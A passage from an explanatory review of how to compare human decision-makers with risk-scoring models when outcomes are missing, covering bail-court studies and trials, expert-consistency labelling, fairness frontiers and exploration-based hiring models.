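In the example, the formula gives 8/20, or 40 percent, far above the true 26 percent, while the straight line gives an estimate that is too low from the same data. The formula is exact only if the lenient judge's extra willingness to release someone is unrelated to that person's risk. That condition fails here because the strict judge has already released most of the safest people, so the extra 20 are riskier than average. Chen and colleagues themselves call the condition overly strong.

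Reading the 40 percent as the risk of the people whom only the lenient judge would release requires *monotonicity*, which means that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. But judges may also differ in whom they trust. Suppose the lenient judge would release 30 people whom the strict judge would detain, and detain 10 whom the strict judge would release. If 9 of the 30 and 1 of the 10 would miss court, the lenient judge still has 20 more releases and 8 more missed dates, which gives 40 percent, though the risk is 30 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second. Rambachan and colleagues consider monotonicity particularly unlikely when the instrument is the random assignment of decision makers.

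### Worst-case bounds

A researcher who trusts none of these assumptions can calculate the risk under the two most extreme possibilities. If all 40 detained defendants would have appeared, the risk in the original example is 6 percent. If all 40 would have missed court, it is 46 percent. The range is as wide as the share of people detained, and more cases of the same kind will not narrow it. A threshold of 20 percent falls inside this range, so the researcher can't tell whether a model that sees only the record should release these defendants.

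A second judge can narrow the range. The lenient judge's cases show that at least 14 of every 100 such defendants miss court and at least 66 appear, so the risk lies between 14 and 34 percent. This calculation assumes that the judges have comparable caseloads, but it does not assume a straight-line relationship or monotonicity.

Rambachan and colleagues propose a compromise between assuming that detained people are as risky as released people with the same record and assuming nothing about them. The researcher sets limits on how much riskier or safer the detained people may be, then calculates the range of risk that follows. Suppose the detained defendants are at least as risky as the released ones, but no more than 30 percentage points riskier. Their risk is then between 10 and 40 percent, which puts the overall risk between 10 and 22 percent. The true overall risk, 26 percent, lies outside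 that range because the detained defendants were in fact 40 points riskier, more than the assumed limit allowed.

A more useful question is often how wrong the simplest assumption must be to change the decision. In the example, the overall risk reaches the 20 percent threshold when the detained defendants' risk is 35 percent, 25 points above that of the released. A judge or defence lawyer can argue about whether a gap that large is plausible. Rambachan and colleagues call the tipping point a "breakdown" level. In their analysis of personal loan applications at a large Australian bank, changing the limit substantially changed which applicants the model rated as low-risk.

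If the range is still too wide, the court needs to observe more outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) bounds the average loss in the worst cases and identifies which missing outcomes would reduce uncertainty the most relative to the cost of obtaining them. In principle, a court could use this calculation to choose a few defendants to release so that it can observe their outcomes, though it would have to justify the risk to other people.

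### Randomising whether the judge sees the recommendation

Ben-Michael and colleagues learn more from a trial in which the judge still decides every case and chance determines only whether the judge sees the model's recommendation. Suppose the trial produces these results.

| Per 100 cases | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released and appears | 54 | 57 |
| Released and misses court | 6 | 7 |
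| Detained | 40 | 36 |

With the recommendation, false negatives rise by 1. Nobody can count the false positives in either column, but we can calculate the change. Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, the same share of each would appear in court if released. With the recommendation, 3 more of the people who would appear are released, so 3 fewer are detained. Total harm therefore changes by 1 − 3ℓ, where ℓ is again the harm of a false positive relative to a false negative. The recommendation reduces total harm if a needless detention is more than a third as bad as a missed court date. This holds whether false positives fell from 20 to 17 or from 35 to 32, which the trial cannot determine.

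D'Amour shows that people who already compare release rates and missed dates in such trials only need to combine them differently to find the change in harm. It equals (1 + ℓ) times the change in missed dates minus ℓ times the change in releases. Here that is (1 + ℓ) − 4ℓ, or 1 − 3ℓ, as before.

The trial provides less evidence about replacing the judge, because the model never decides a case alone. Researchers can calculate what the model would have recommended in each case, but they see the outcome only if the judge released the defendant. They therefore don't know what would have happened to people whom the judge detained and the model would release. If such a person would miss court, the model's error has a harm of 1, and if the person would appear, the judge's error has a harm of ℓ. Each of these cases therefore adds 1 + ℓ to the uncertainty in the difference in harm between judge and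 model. If the model would release 10 of the 40 people detained without a recommendation and ℓ is 1, that difference is uncertain by 20 units of harm per 100 cases, while the measured benefit of showing the recommendation was only 2.

A model that is harsher than the judge would release few people whom the judge detained, so the comparison can be fairly precise despite their missing outcomes. This helps explain how Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the Dane County score, which was usually harsher than the judge, would cause more false positives. The same design would reveal much less about a model intended mainly to release more people.

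Using both halves of the trial can narrow the range. Suppose the model would release 80 people in every 100. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 65 of those 80, of whom 62 appear and 3 miss court. With it, the judge releases 70, of whom 58 appear and 12 miss court. Using the more lenient half alone, we can infer that between 12 and 22 of the 80 would miss court. But we know from the other half that at least 62 would appear, so the upper limit falls to 18. D'Amour notes that this improves on the earlier approach, which used only the decision-maker with the highest release rate.

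The design has two main assumptions. The first is that showing the judge a recommendation affects the defendant only through the judge's decision. This could fail if a judge told a defendant that he had been scored as likely to flee, and hearing this changed the defendant's behaviour. The second is that recommendations in earlier cases do not affect later ones. A judge who has seen hundreds of scores may start to estimate them unaided, which would make the two halves of the trial more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests to make this second assumption more credible.

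### When experts agree

These methods reveal little about people whom every judge detains. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova suggest treating the judges' agreement as evidence of the outcome. They train a model to predict the human decision, which is possible because every case has one. If the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below 5 percent, they fill in the outcome that the experts' decision implies. In a bail court, that would mean recording a missed court date for defendants whom nearly every judge would detain. Reweighting can then correct for missing outcomes in the remaining cases, if those outcomes are missing at random.

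The researchers tested the idea on records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the label is whether the child enters an out-of-home placement within two years. Only investigated referrals count as labelled. Filling in the missing labels made little difference on the real data, probably because there were almost no referrals that workers were nearly certain to reject. The researchers then altered the data so that workers correctly rejected every referral except those they had been very likely to investigate. A model trained only on investigated referrals did badly on the rejected ones, and tests on investigated referrals alone did not reveal the problem. Filling in the missing labels fixed it. Because the altered data guaranteed that the workers' rejections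 were correct, this test shows how much their agreement can help when it is correct, but doesn't show how often that happens.

Judges can also agree because they share a mistake. Suppose every judge in a county detains defendants with out-of-state addresses, although only 15 percent of them would miss court if released. The records would look like those for a group that judges rightly consider dangerous, with many detentions and no outcomes. Filling in the missing labels from the judges' decisions would teach the model that nearly all of these defendants miss court. The model would then detain them too and entrench the mistake. Goldberg's psychologists also seem to have shared errors, since averaging the judgments of all 29 removed little of their error in weighting the test scores.

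In a fuller paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the observed data alone cannot show whether the experts' agreement is correct. They suggest comparing the experts' consistent decisions across demographic groups, but do not regard the comparison as conclusive. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether to trust the agreement.

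The researchers offer a way to distinguish agreement among many experts from the habit of one. If a single worker covers most night shifts, a model may predict the decisions on night calls with great confidence only because that worker is consistent. To detect this, the researchers estimate how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. They don't count a prediction as agreement if it depends heavily on one or a few workers. This removes individual quirks but leaves any misconception that the whole office shares.

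Their method can also help when the outcome a model is trained to predict is only a proxy for the one that matters. Hotline workers consistently treated some referrals as high-risk when a model trained on placements did not, perhaps because a child can be in danger without needing to leave home. Learning from the workers in these cases made the model significantly more precise at identifying them, though relying on the workers' agreement might also carry a prejudice into the model.

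Shen and colleagues had more direct evidence of what experts think. Three to five experts had reviewed a summary of each cardiac-arrest patient whose outcome was hidden and estimated the chance of recovery if life support had continued. Models with similar AUCs on patients with known outcomes gave substantially different probabilities for patients with hidden outcomes. Conventional tests would therefore miss a difference that matters in the cases where doctors and families most need a prediction. Training the researchers' own model to match the experts more closely generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as beliefs, not truth. If doctors are too pessimistic about certain patients, the reviewers may be too.

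### Accuracy and fairness when outcomes are missing

Missing outcomes also complicate comparisons between groups. A model may look equally accurate for two groups among released defendants but be much less accurate for one of them overall, if judges detained more of that group or detained them for different reasons. *Beyond the Training Distribution* warns that missing outcomes can distort estimates of a model's performance for groups with few labelled cases.

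This matters in law because, in the United States, an employer's selection procedure that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. Liu and colleagues describe the choice between decision rules with an *accuracy-fairness frontier*. They score each rule on three measures: its error rate in each of two groups, and the gap between the groups in how often it acts against people. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule does at least as well on all three and better on at least one. When outcomes are missing, nobody knows the error rates, so it is unclear which rules are on the frontier.

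One solution is to assume that the current rule is right about everyone whose outcome was never seen. Suppose a court's rule detains everyone with a certain record. Past judges released 70 of every 100 such people, of whom 60 appeared and 10 missed court. Assume the other 30 would all have missed court. Detaining all 100 would then be wrong in 60 cases, and releasing them all would be wrong in 40. If any of the 30 would have appeared, detention does even worse, so release makes at least 20 fewer mistakes. If judges had instead released only 50, of whom 42 appeared and 8 missed court, the same assumption would give 42 mistakes for detention and 58 for release, and the data would not settle which is better.

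Liu and colleagues prove that this reasoning extends to whole decision rules. If the current rule is off the frontier even under the assumption that favours it most, a single alternative lowers the error rate in both groups without widening the gap between them, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. The alternative uses only the recorded facts, not group membership. This result is stronger than most worst-case bounds because a court could act on it without knowing why past judges detained anyone. If outcomes are missing at random, the researchers can also estimate the frontier itself.

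The worst-case result treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which many courts would reject. It also excludes records for which past judges released nobody, so it does not cover the out-of-state defendants whom every judge detained. A rule can pass the test and still be a bad one, because passing means only that some pattern of missing outcomes would put it on the frontier. Liu and colleagues are still developing the software and the first applications to real data.

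## Bail: judges against risk scores

Bail courts are a good place to compare judges with models because bail judges are usually required by law to consider only what the defendant might do if released, and scheduling often assigns cases to them more or less at random. The main studies seem to contradict each other. In New York City and in a second large city, a model would have done better than most judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, decisions based on a score alone would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judge's decisions did.

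### Whom stricter judges jail

The founding study, by Kleinberg and colleagues, covered 758,027 New York City defendants. Their model used the charge, the criminal record and other recorded facts to predict missed court dates, the only risk that state law allowed judges to consider. The model gave the riskiest 1 percent of defendants a 62.6 percent chance of missing court, yet judges released 48.5 percent of them. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed court, so the judges were mostly not picking out the safe ones.

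The judges ranked defendants differently from the model, so a high threshold for jail can't by itself explain why they released risky people. If judges differed only in their thresholds, stricter judges would start by jailing the riskiest people whom lenient judges release. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all the extra defendants they jailed from the riskiest 12.0 percent, but only 33.2 percent of them came from that group. Compared with the most lenient fifth, stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants and cut missed court dates by 18.7 percent. If they had jailed people in the model's order, they could have achieved the same cut by jailing only 6.3 points more, or a 32.9 percent cut with the full 13.0.

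The study is better known for a larger simulation, in which the model reorders every decision. If the model jails people at the same rate as the judges, missed court dates fall by 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the number of people in jail can fall by 41.8 percent without an increase in missed dates. These figures are less certain because the simulation releases people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to impute their outcomes. Information that only the judges had could make the gain look too large, though Kleinberg and colleagues found broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about it. They also found a similar pattern among 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties.

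The reordering also reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could be done while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. This makes it less likely that judges did worse than the model because they were pursuing goals it ignored, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally. Kleinberg and colleagues present the figures as the size of the possible gain and expect courts to use the model as advice.

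Later work by Ashesh Rambachan examined 25 high-volume judges in New York individually and found that at least 20 percent made systematic prediction mistakes. The other judges did not necessarily predict well, because that figure is a minimum.

### Overriding a score

The New York results compare judges with a model they never saw, whereas *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who saw a score and could override it. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had developed its own score and updated it several times. Defendants in the top risk category for new crime, about 16 percent of cases, came with a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode 54 percent of these recommendations and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

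A judge may override a score for two reasons. One judge wants to release more people than the score's designers did but agrees about who is riskiest, while another disagrees about who is riskiest. Only the second kind of disagreement tests skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate:

cost of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − score's misconduct rate at the same release rate

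Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again, and both rates cover only released defendants. If a judge releases 85 percent of defendants, the comparison is with a rule that releases the 85 percent with the lowest risk scores. The researchers estimated how those people would have behaved by extrapolating from strict to lenient judges.

On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the score and 10 percent did better. The journal version that Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 has the same split. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of people.

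A judge does worse than a lottery only by detaining people who are safer than average. Judges overall appear to have done this. The misconduct rate was 15.9 percent among released defendants, but would have been an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, these rates imply that only about 9 percent of those detained would have missed court or been arrested again. That figure is rough. If the 14.7 percent estimate were one percentage point higher, which is within its margin of error, the rate for the detained would be about 15 percent, close to the rate among the released. The estimate that 69 percent did worse than a lottery is also much less precise than the estimate that 90 percent did worse than the score.

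Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the city's misconduct rate among those released. But it would have raised the number of incidents. About 13.2 of every 100 defendants committed misconduct under the judges' decisions, compared with 14.7 if everyone were released, because people in jail can't miss court. The score's advantage is easier to defend as a reason to replace judges because it requires no extra releases. At the judges' own release rates, following the score would have prevented about 300 incidents a year.

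The main result depends on the extrapolation. If the researchers had assumed nothing about the detained and ignored the random assignment of judges, the share of judges who did worse than the score could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. But when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst or best about everyone beyond that point, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse. Results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society.

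### What the better judges use

A court that replaced every judge with the score would also lose the 10 percent who beat it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared a stronger and a weaker group of judges. The stronger group included judges whose estimated probability of doing worse than the score was below 90 percent. Some of them probably do worse than the score, so the contrasts between the groups are only suggestive.

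Both groups overrode the score about equally often, in similar cases and for defendants with similar records. The difference seems to be how they used private information. In this city, most of that information was on paper. Judges generally decided before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes. They used a report that listed the score, its inputs, the defendant's race, sex and address, and a description of the charges. A court officer could add warnings, for example that the defendant might threaten a witness.

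The researchers then repeated the "predicted judge" test separately for each group. The weaker judges, like the judges in New York, did worse than a model of their own decisions, while the stronger judges did better than theirs. In terms of the error formula, the stronger judges' private information reduced error more than the noise that came with it increased error, and the reverse was true for the weaker judges. An average over all judges, like the one from New York, can hide a minority who do better than their models.

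The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the court officer's warnings, which predicted more. They also overreacted to cases in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. After hearing such a case, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

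The weaker judges also relied more on cash bail and did worse among the defendants released on it. Cash bail makes release depend on whether a defendant can raise the money, which may have led to the release of some risky defendants and the detention of some safe ones. The stronger judges were more likely to order treatment for addiction or counselling for mental illness. In a survey about how they set cash bail, the stronger judges put much more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race.

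A defendant's mental illness isn't always a reason to override a score. Policy Research Associates, which studied how courts use pretrial scores, found that the scores predicted misconduct equally well whatever a person's mental health or substance use. It advises courts to use that information to arrange treatment, not to override the score. The two findings are compatible if the stronger judges did well partly by choosing conditions that helped people come back to court. They would then have changed the outcome as well as predicted it, which a score can't do by itself.

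A court that wanted to let only the stronger judges override risk scores would have trouble identifying them. Skill was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's estimated performance in the first and second halves of the data, after correction for statistical noise. But most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who belongs in the top 10 percent. Experience, a law degree, party and past work as a prosecutor didn't help to predict which judges were stronger. The only significant predictor was a career in law enforcement. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

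### The Wisconsin trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, where the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Seeing the score made the judge agree with its recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often, but the share of wrong decisions about new crime did not change. The researchers concluded that, to get the most benefit, a court should show the score only when the violence flag is on and the other two scores are fairly high. Even this would prevent only about one mistake per hundred cases.

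The score alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, with no clear reduction in false negatives. How much this matters depends on ℓ, the relative harm of a false positive. For values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100, the judge was clearly better at 1.78 and above, and neither was clearly better below that.

The researchers also gave Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, the score's inputs for each defendant and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's and produced more false positives. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because Llama 3 is now an old model and received only the score's inputs, not the police narrative or courtroom argument that a language model could in principle read.

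These data are interim and cover about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results of giving judges the score as advice, and they agree with the interim ones. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, 45 percent got a signature bond when the court had the score and 58 percent when it didn't, so the score changed decisions. But new crime followed in 28 percent of all cases with the score and 27 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The final summary does not compare the judge with the score alone, so the finding on that comparison still rests on the interim data.

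Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have ranked people badly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Cash bail may also have had little effect on what defendants did. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect prediction could have prevented little crime.

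### The Utah trial

The Utah trial tested the same score on judges with the opposite tendency. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases. Without the score, judges released 18 percent of defendants without cash bail. In 53 percent of all cases, they imposed cash bail although the score's recommendation was release on a promise to return. When judges saw the score, the share released without cash bail rose to about 24 percent.

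The judges and the score each seem to have had some information that the other lacked. In cases decided without the score where it would have recommended release, new crime followed 9.8 percent of the time when the judge also chose release and 14.0 percent when the judge chose cash bail. Among people the judge released, the rate was 9.8 percent if the score would also have recommended release and 17.4 percent if it would have recommended something stricter. These raw rates are only a hint, since cash bail itself may have changed what people did, for example by keeping them in jail.

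Whether the extra releases were an improvement depends on how much weight each harm is given. According to the Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*, the trials were to test whether the score reduces missed court dates, new crime, new violent crime or days in jail without making any of the others worse. That standard doesn't require deciding how many days in jail one crime is worth, but it gives no answer if one measure improves and another gets worse. Imai and colleagues instead calculate results for many combinations of weights. Decisions made with the score generally look better when cash bail is treated as a greater harm, because the score moved judges towards release. Under other combinations, decisions without it are better, or the data don't show which are better. The paper mainly demonstrates this method, so it does not give a single verdict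 on the score.

### Recommendations and blame

The Wisconsin and Utah judges saw a score and a recommendation together. A recommendation combines the score's estimate of risk with a choice of threshold. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) separates their effects using about 131,000 cases from Kentucky. Judges there could already hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without cash bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the calculation of risk stayed the same.

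After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without cash bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31 percent. The change should have been small if judges used recommendations only as information about risk. Some of the increase may have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels before the law required them to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the rest, Albright attributes to the recommendation itself a 30 to 40 percent increase in releases without cash bail for defendants just below the high-risk line.

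Albright's explanation is blame. A bad release is a visible mistake, while a needless detention stays hidden. Suppose a demand for cash leads to detention with probability q, and the defendant will commit misconduct with probability p if released. In Albright's model, a judge demands cash when

p × (blame for a bad release) > q × (cost to the judge of a detention)

If q is 50 percent and the judge fears a bad release twice as much as a detention, the judge demands cash from anyone whose risk of missing court is above 25 percent. That includes the fictional man, whose risk is 31 percent. If the judge can point to a recommendation and expects only half the blame, the threshold rises to 50 percent and the judge releases him without demanding cash, even though the judge's estimate of his risk has not changed.

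The Kentucky results fit this account, but also others. Judges may have deferred to the legislature, or avoided overrides because each one required a reason, even one as brief as "flight risk". Albright also finds an increase of about 15 points among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all. Judges could have learned little about these defendants from the risk level, so the increase suggests that the recommendation had a separate effect, whatever the judges' motive. It doesn't show that judges became better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

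The effect also gives whoever sets the threshold great influence. Kentucky's recommendation of release covered 90 percent of defendants, although judges had previously released only 32 percent without cash bail. A threshold of 4 points on the state's 24-point scale would have matched the old rate, but the law effectively set it at 14. In a county with a low threshold, the same effect could push judges towards jail, since a judge who releases someone against a recommendation may expect more blame if the release goes wrong.

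Judges also apply scores selectively. Albright cites research by Stevenson and Doleac, among others, as evidence that judges may respond to a score differently depending on a defendant's age or wealth. These differences may reflect considerations other than risk, rather than prediction mistakes. In sentencing, which Stevenson and Doleac studied, the law lets judges pursue several aims at once, so a judge may think that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend but deserves a shorter sentence. Bail law usually gives judges less room for such considerations.

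### Why the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from where they set the threshold for release. Kleinberg's and Angelova's teams each compared judges with a model that released the same share of people. Ben-Michael's team used the cut-off built into the Wisconsin score's recommendations, which was harsher than the judge. A score can do better than judges at the same release rate and still do worse than them at its built-in cut-off. In the invented figures below, 25 of 100 defendants would commit a new crime if released without cash bail.

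| Per 100 defendants | Judge | Score at its own cut-off | Score at the judge's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| False positives | 14 | 26 | 12 |
| False negatives | 19 | 11 | 17 |
| All mistakes | 33 | 37 | 29 |

This score ranks defendants better than the judge does. If its cut-off is set to require cash bail as often as the judge does, it produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. At its own cut-off, it produces nearly twice as many false positives as the judge and more mistakes overall. A court that saw only the first two columns might reject the score when it only needed to change the cut-off.

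The two trials show how much the results depend on the cut-off and the local judges. Dane County and Utah used the same nine-factor score, but each had its own table for converting scores into recommendations. Using the score alone would have increased needless cash bail in Dane County but almost certainly reduced it in Utah, where the recommendation was stricter than simple release in about 34 percent of cases and judges imposed cash bail or detention in about 82 percent.

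Thresholds may not explain everything, because the Dane County score also seems to have ranked people poorly. It came from a national tool, while the mid-Atlantic city had fitted its score to local defendants. Complexity probably matters less, since Angelova and colleagues report that their city's simple points score performed nearly as well as the kind of machine-learning model used in New York. The city's score was still not especially powerful. If the city had released only the defendants the score recommended, just over 80 percent of the total, their misconduct rate would have been 13.8 percent, compared with 14.7 percent for a lottery. About half of the 2.4-point gap between judges and the score comes from judges doing worse than chance, so a similar score might add little in a court with better judges.

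The Dane County judge may have been better than most of the mid-Atlantic judges. If that judge resembled the best tenth of them, the two studies would agree. The Dane County judge may also have been better informed, having decided at a hearing with lawyers, while the mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from a report before anyone spoke. But hearings cannot fully explain the difference, because New York judges also saw defendants and heard lawyers, and a model still ranked defendants better than they did.

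Differences in the outcome studied explain less. New York's main result concerns missed court dates and Wisconsin's concerns new crime, but the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than their score on both. The weak effect of cash bail may explain why advice did not reduce crime in Dane County. It does not explain why the score alone would have produced more false positives, because those depend on what people would do without cash bail. The Dane County sample is also small, so it is harder to rule out that advice prevented one or two mistakes per hundred cases than that it had a large benefit.

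The studies also answer different questions. The mid-Atlantic result means that most judges who had a score would have done better by following it while releasing the same share of defendants. It doesn't show whether seeing the score made their decisions better or worse than they would have been without it. The Wisconsin trial directly measures the effect of seeing the score and finds none, as would be expected if judges ignored good advice, followed poor advice or did some of each. It is still unresolved whether the Dane County judge's decisions would be better than the score's recommendations if both required cash bail from the same number of people.

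## Hiring: models trained on past selections

Employers rarely have a label that records what an applicant went on to do, as a missed court date does for a defendant. Their records show whom they interviewed and hired, so a model trained on those records predicts the employer's own choices. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) mentions an audit of one résumé-screening model in which the two features that counted most in an applicant's favour were the name Jared and having played lacrosse in high school.

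Their own study tests whether a model could find stronger applicants than recruiters do without interviewing a narrower range of people. The data cover 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters there read each application without meeting the applicant and reject 95 percent. Interviewing the rest takes skilled employees away from other work, and nine in ten interviews do not lead to a hire.

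### A bonus for uncertainty

Li and colleagues trained two models on people the company had interviewed before 2018 and tested them on the 39,947 people who applied later. The label was whether the company hired the person, meaning that it made an offer and the applicant accepted. The standard model estimates each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and selects the applicants with the highest estimates. It ranks people only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.64 among past interviewees.

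The exploring model starts from the same kind of estimate and adds a bonus for applicants about whom the data say little:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × B

B = √[(x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the list of an applicant's recorded features, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much those features vary in the training data. B is large when an applicant has features that are rare among past interviewees. The number 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95 percent margin of error, so the score is roughly the highest estimate consistent with the data.

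For a single rare feature, B is about 1/√n, where n is the number of past interviewees who had it. Suppose the company has interviewed 100 people with theatre degrees and hired 15. The next theatre graduate has a predicted chance of 0.15 and a bonus of 1.96/10, or about 0.20, for a score of 0.35. A business graduate with a predicted chance of 0.30 gets almost no bonus, because the company has interviewed thousands of similar people, so the theatre graduate gets the interview. After 300 more such interviews, the bonus has halved. Theatre graduates now score 0.25 and rank below the business graduate if the company still hires 15 percent of them, but they stay ahead if the rate has risen to 28 percent. Under the standard model, the company would not have interviewed them and so would never have collected this evidence.

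| | Hires per 100 interviews | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share of interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10 | 9.4% | 34% |
| Standard model | 32 (estimate) | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27 (estimate) | 24.3% | 38% |

Both models seem to find far more people whom the company would hire, but they select very different people. Black and Hispanic people made up about 13 percent of applicants. Compared with recruiters, the standard model gave them less than half the share of interviews and the exploring model more than twice the share, although nobody had programmed the exploring model to seek diversity. It gave Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because the training data contained fewer of them. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's inputs, these applicants still received 14 percent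 of interviews, and the hiring rate fell only slightly.

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates because nobody knows whether the company would have hired the people its recruiters turned away. Li and colleagues calculated them by reweighting the outcomes of interviewed applicants with similar records. This assumes that outcomes are missing at random, which is more believable here than in a bail court because the recruiters had little information that the model lacked, apart from details such as a university's name rather than only its rank.

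The researchers could also test the assumption, because applicants went at random to strict or lenient recruiters. The few applicants whom strict recruiters let through did no better at interview than those whom lenient recruiters let through, as they should have if recruiters had useful private information. Among people who got interviews, whose outcomes need no estimating, the recruiters' apparent preferences had almost no relation to who was later successful. In the error formula, then, the recruiters' private information was worth very little, and replacing them at this stage would have lost almost nothing.

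It is less clear how long the gain in diversity would last. The bonus shrinks as data accumulate, so the exploring model keeps selecting a group only if its members do well at interview. The Black and Hispanic share of its selections did not fall over the 16 months of the test. But the test was retrospective, so the model could learn only from those of its selections whom the company had also interviewed. In a simulation where Black applicants became steadily more successful at interview, the exploring model soon selected many more of them. The standard model took much longer to catch up because it selected so few of them for interview.

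### What "hired" measures

The standard model's 32 percent is how often a second group of judges agrees with it. After the interviews, a hiring team grades each applicant on technical skill, communication and cultural fit, and then votes. If the team undervalues people with foreign accents, the company hires fewer of them, and a model trained on its hires will learn to do the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their results as an improvement by the company's own standards. A company that trusts its interviewers would save much of their time with either model, but the hiring team's agreement doesn't show whether the company would also get better employees.

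The company's records provide little evidence on this question, because only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had a job performance rating. Among those rated, the workers recruiters would have favoured did slightly worse, if anything, while the models' scores had a weak positive relation to performance. That is mildly reassuring, but the rated workers are the few who got through every earlier stage.

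Even a small change in the label a model is trained to predict can affect who gets interviewed. Being hired depends partly on whether the applicant accepts the offer, so the researchers also trained models to predict offers. These models again did better than recruiters, but the standard version now gave less than 2 percent of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants.

Li and colleagues describe two common labels that are worse. Some vendors train a model to predict the recruiter's decision to interview, which produces an imitation model that copies the bias recruiters share. Others predict hiring but count everyone who never got an interview as a failure. That treats every past rejection as correct, so if a tired recruiter skipped an applicant, the mistake counts against later applicants with similar résumés.

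### Managers who overrule a test

A firm can avoid some of these problems by training a model on what workers do after they start. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studies a test developed that way, which fifteen firms used to hire for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and a formula rated them green, yellow or red based on which answers had predicted success in the job.

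The researchers mainly measured how long workers stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first several weeks in paid training. Among workers who had left, greens stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which let the researchers compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed substantially longer.

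Managers saw the ratings but could hire whom they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant over an unhired green one, or a red applicant over an unhired yellow or green one. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. Instead, their workers left sooner, even when the applicant pools had similar scores. The managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster work, because in the firms that measured output per hour, exceptions were not associated with higher output.

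This is close to the result for bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, and here the managers had interviewed the applicants. The evidence is weaker in one respect, because the data do not record job offers. A manager whose green applicants all took other jobs would look like one who had ignored the test. The managers also decided how often to overrule the test, so those who did so frequently may have differed in other ways. As with Grove and Meehl's broken legs, some exceptions could still have been right even though exceptions did worse on average.

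### AI that interviews and AI that reads résumés

An employer can also use AI to collect information and leave the decision to a person. Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this arrangement with 70,000 applicants for real jobs. All 48 postings were for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The study randomly assigned applicants to speak to a human recruiter, speak to an AI voice agent or choose between them. In every group, human recruiters then assessed the interview and a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

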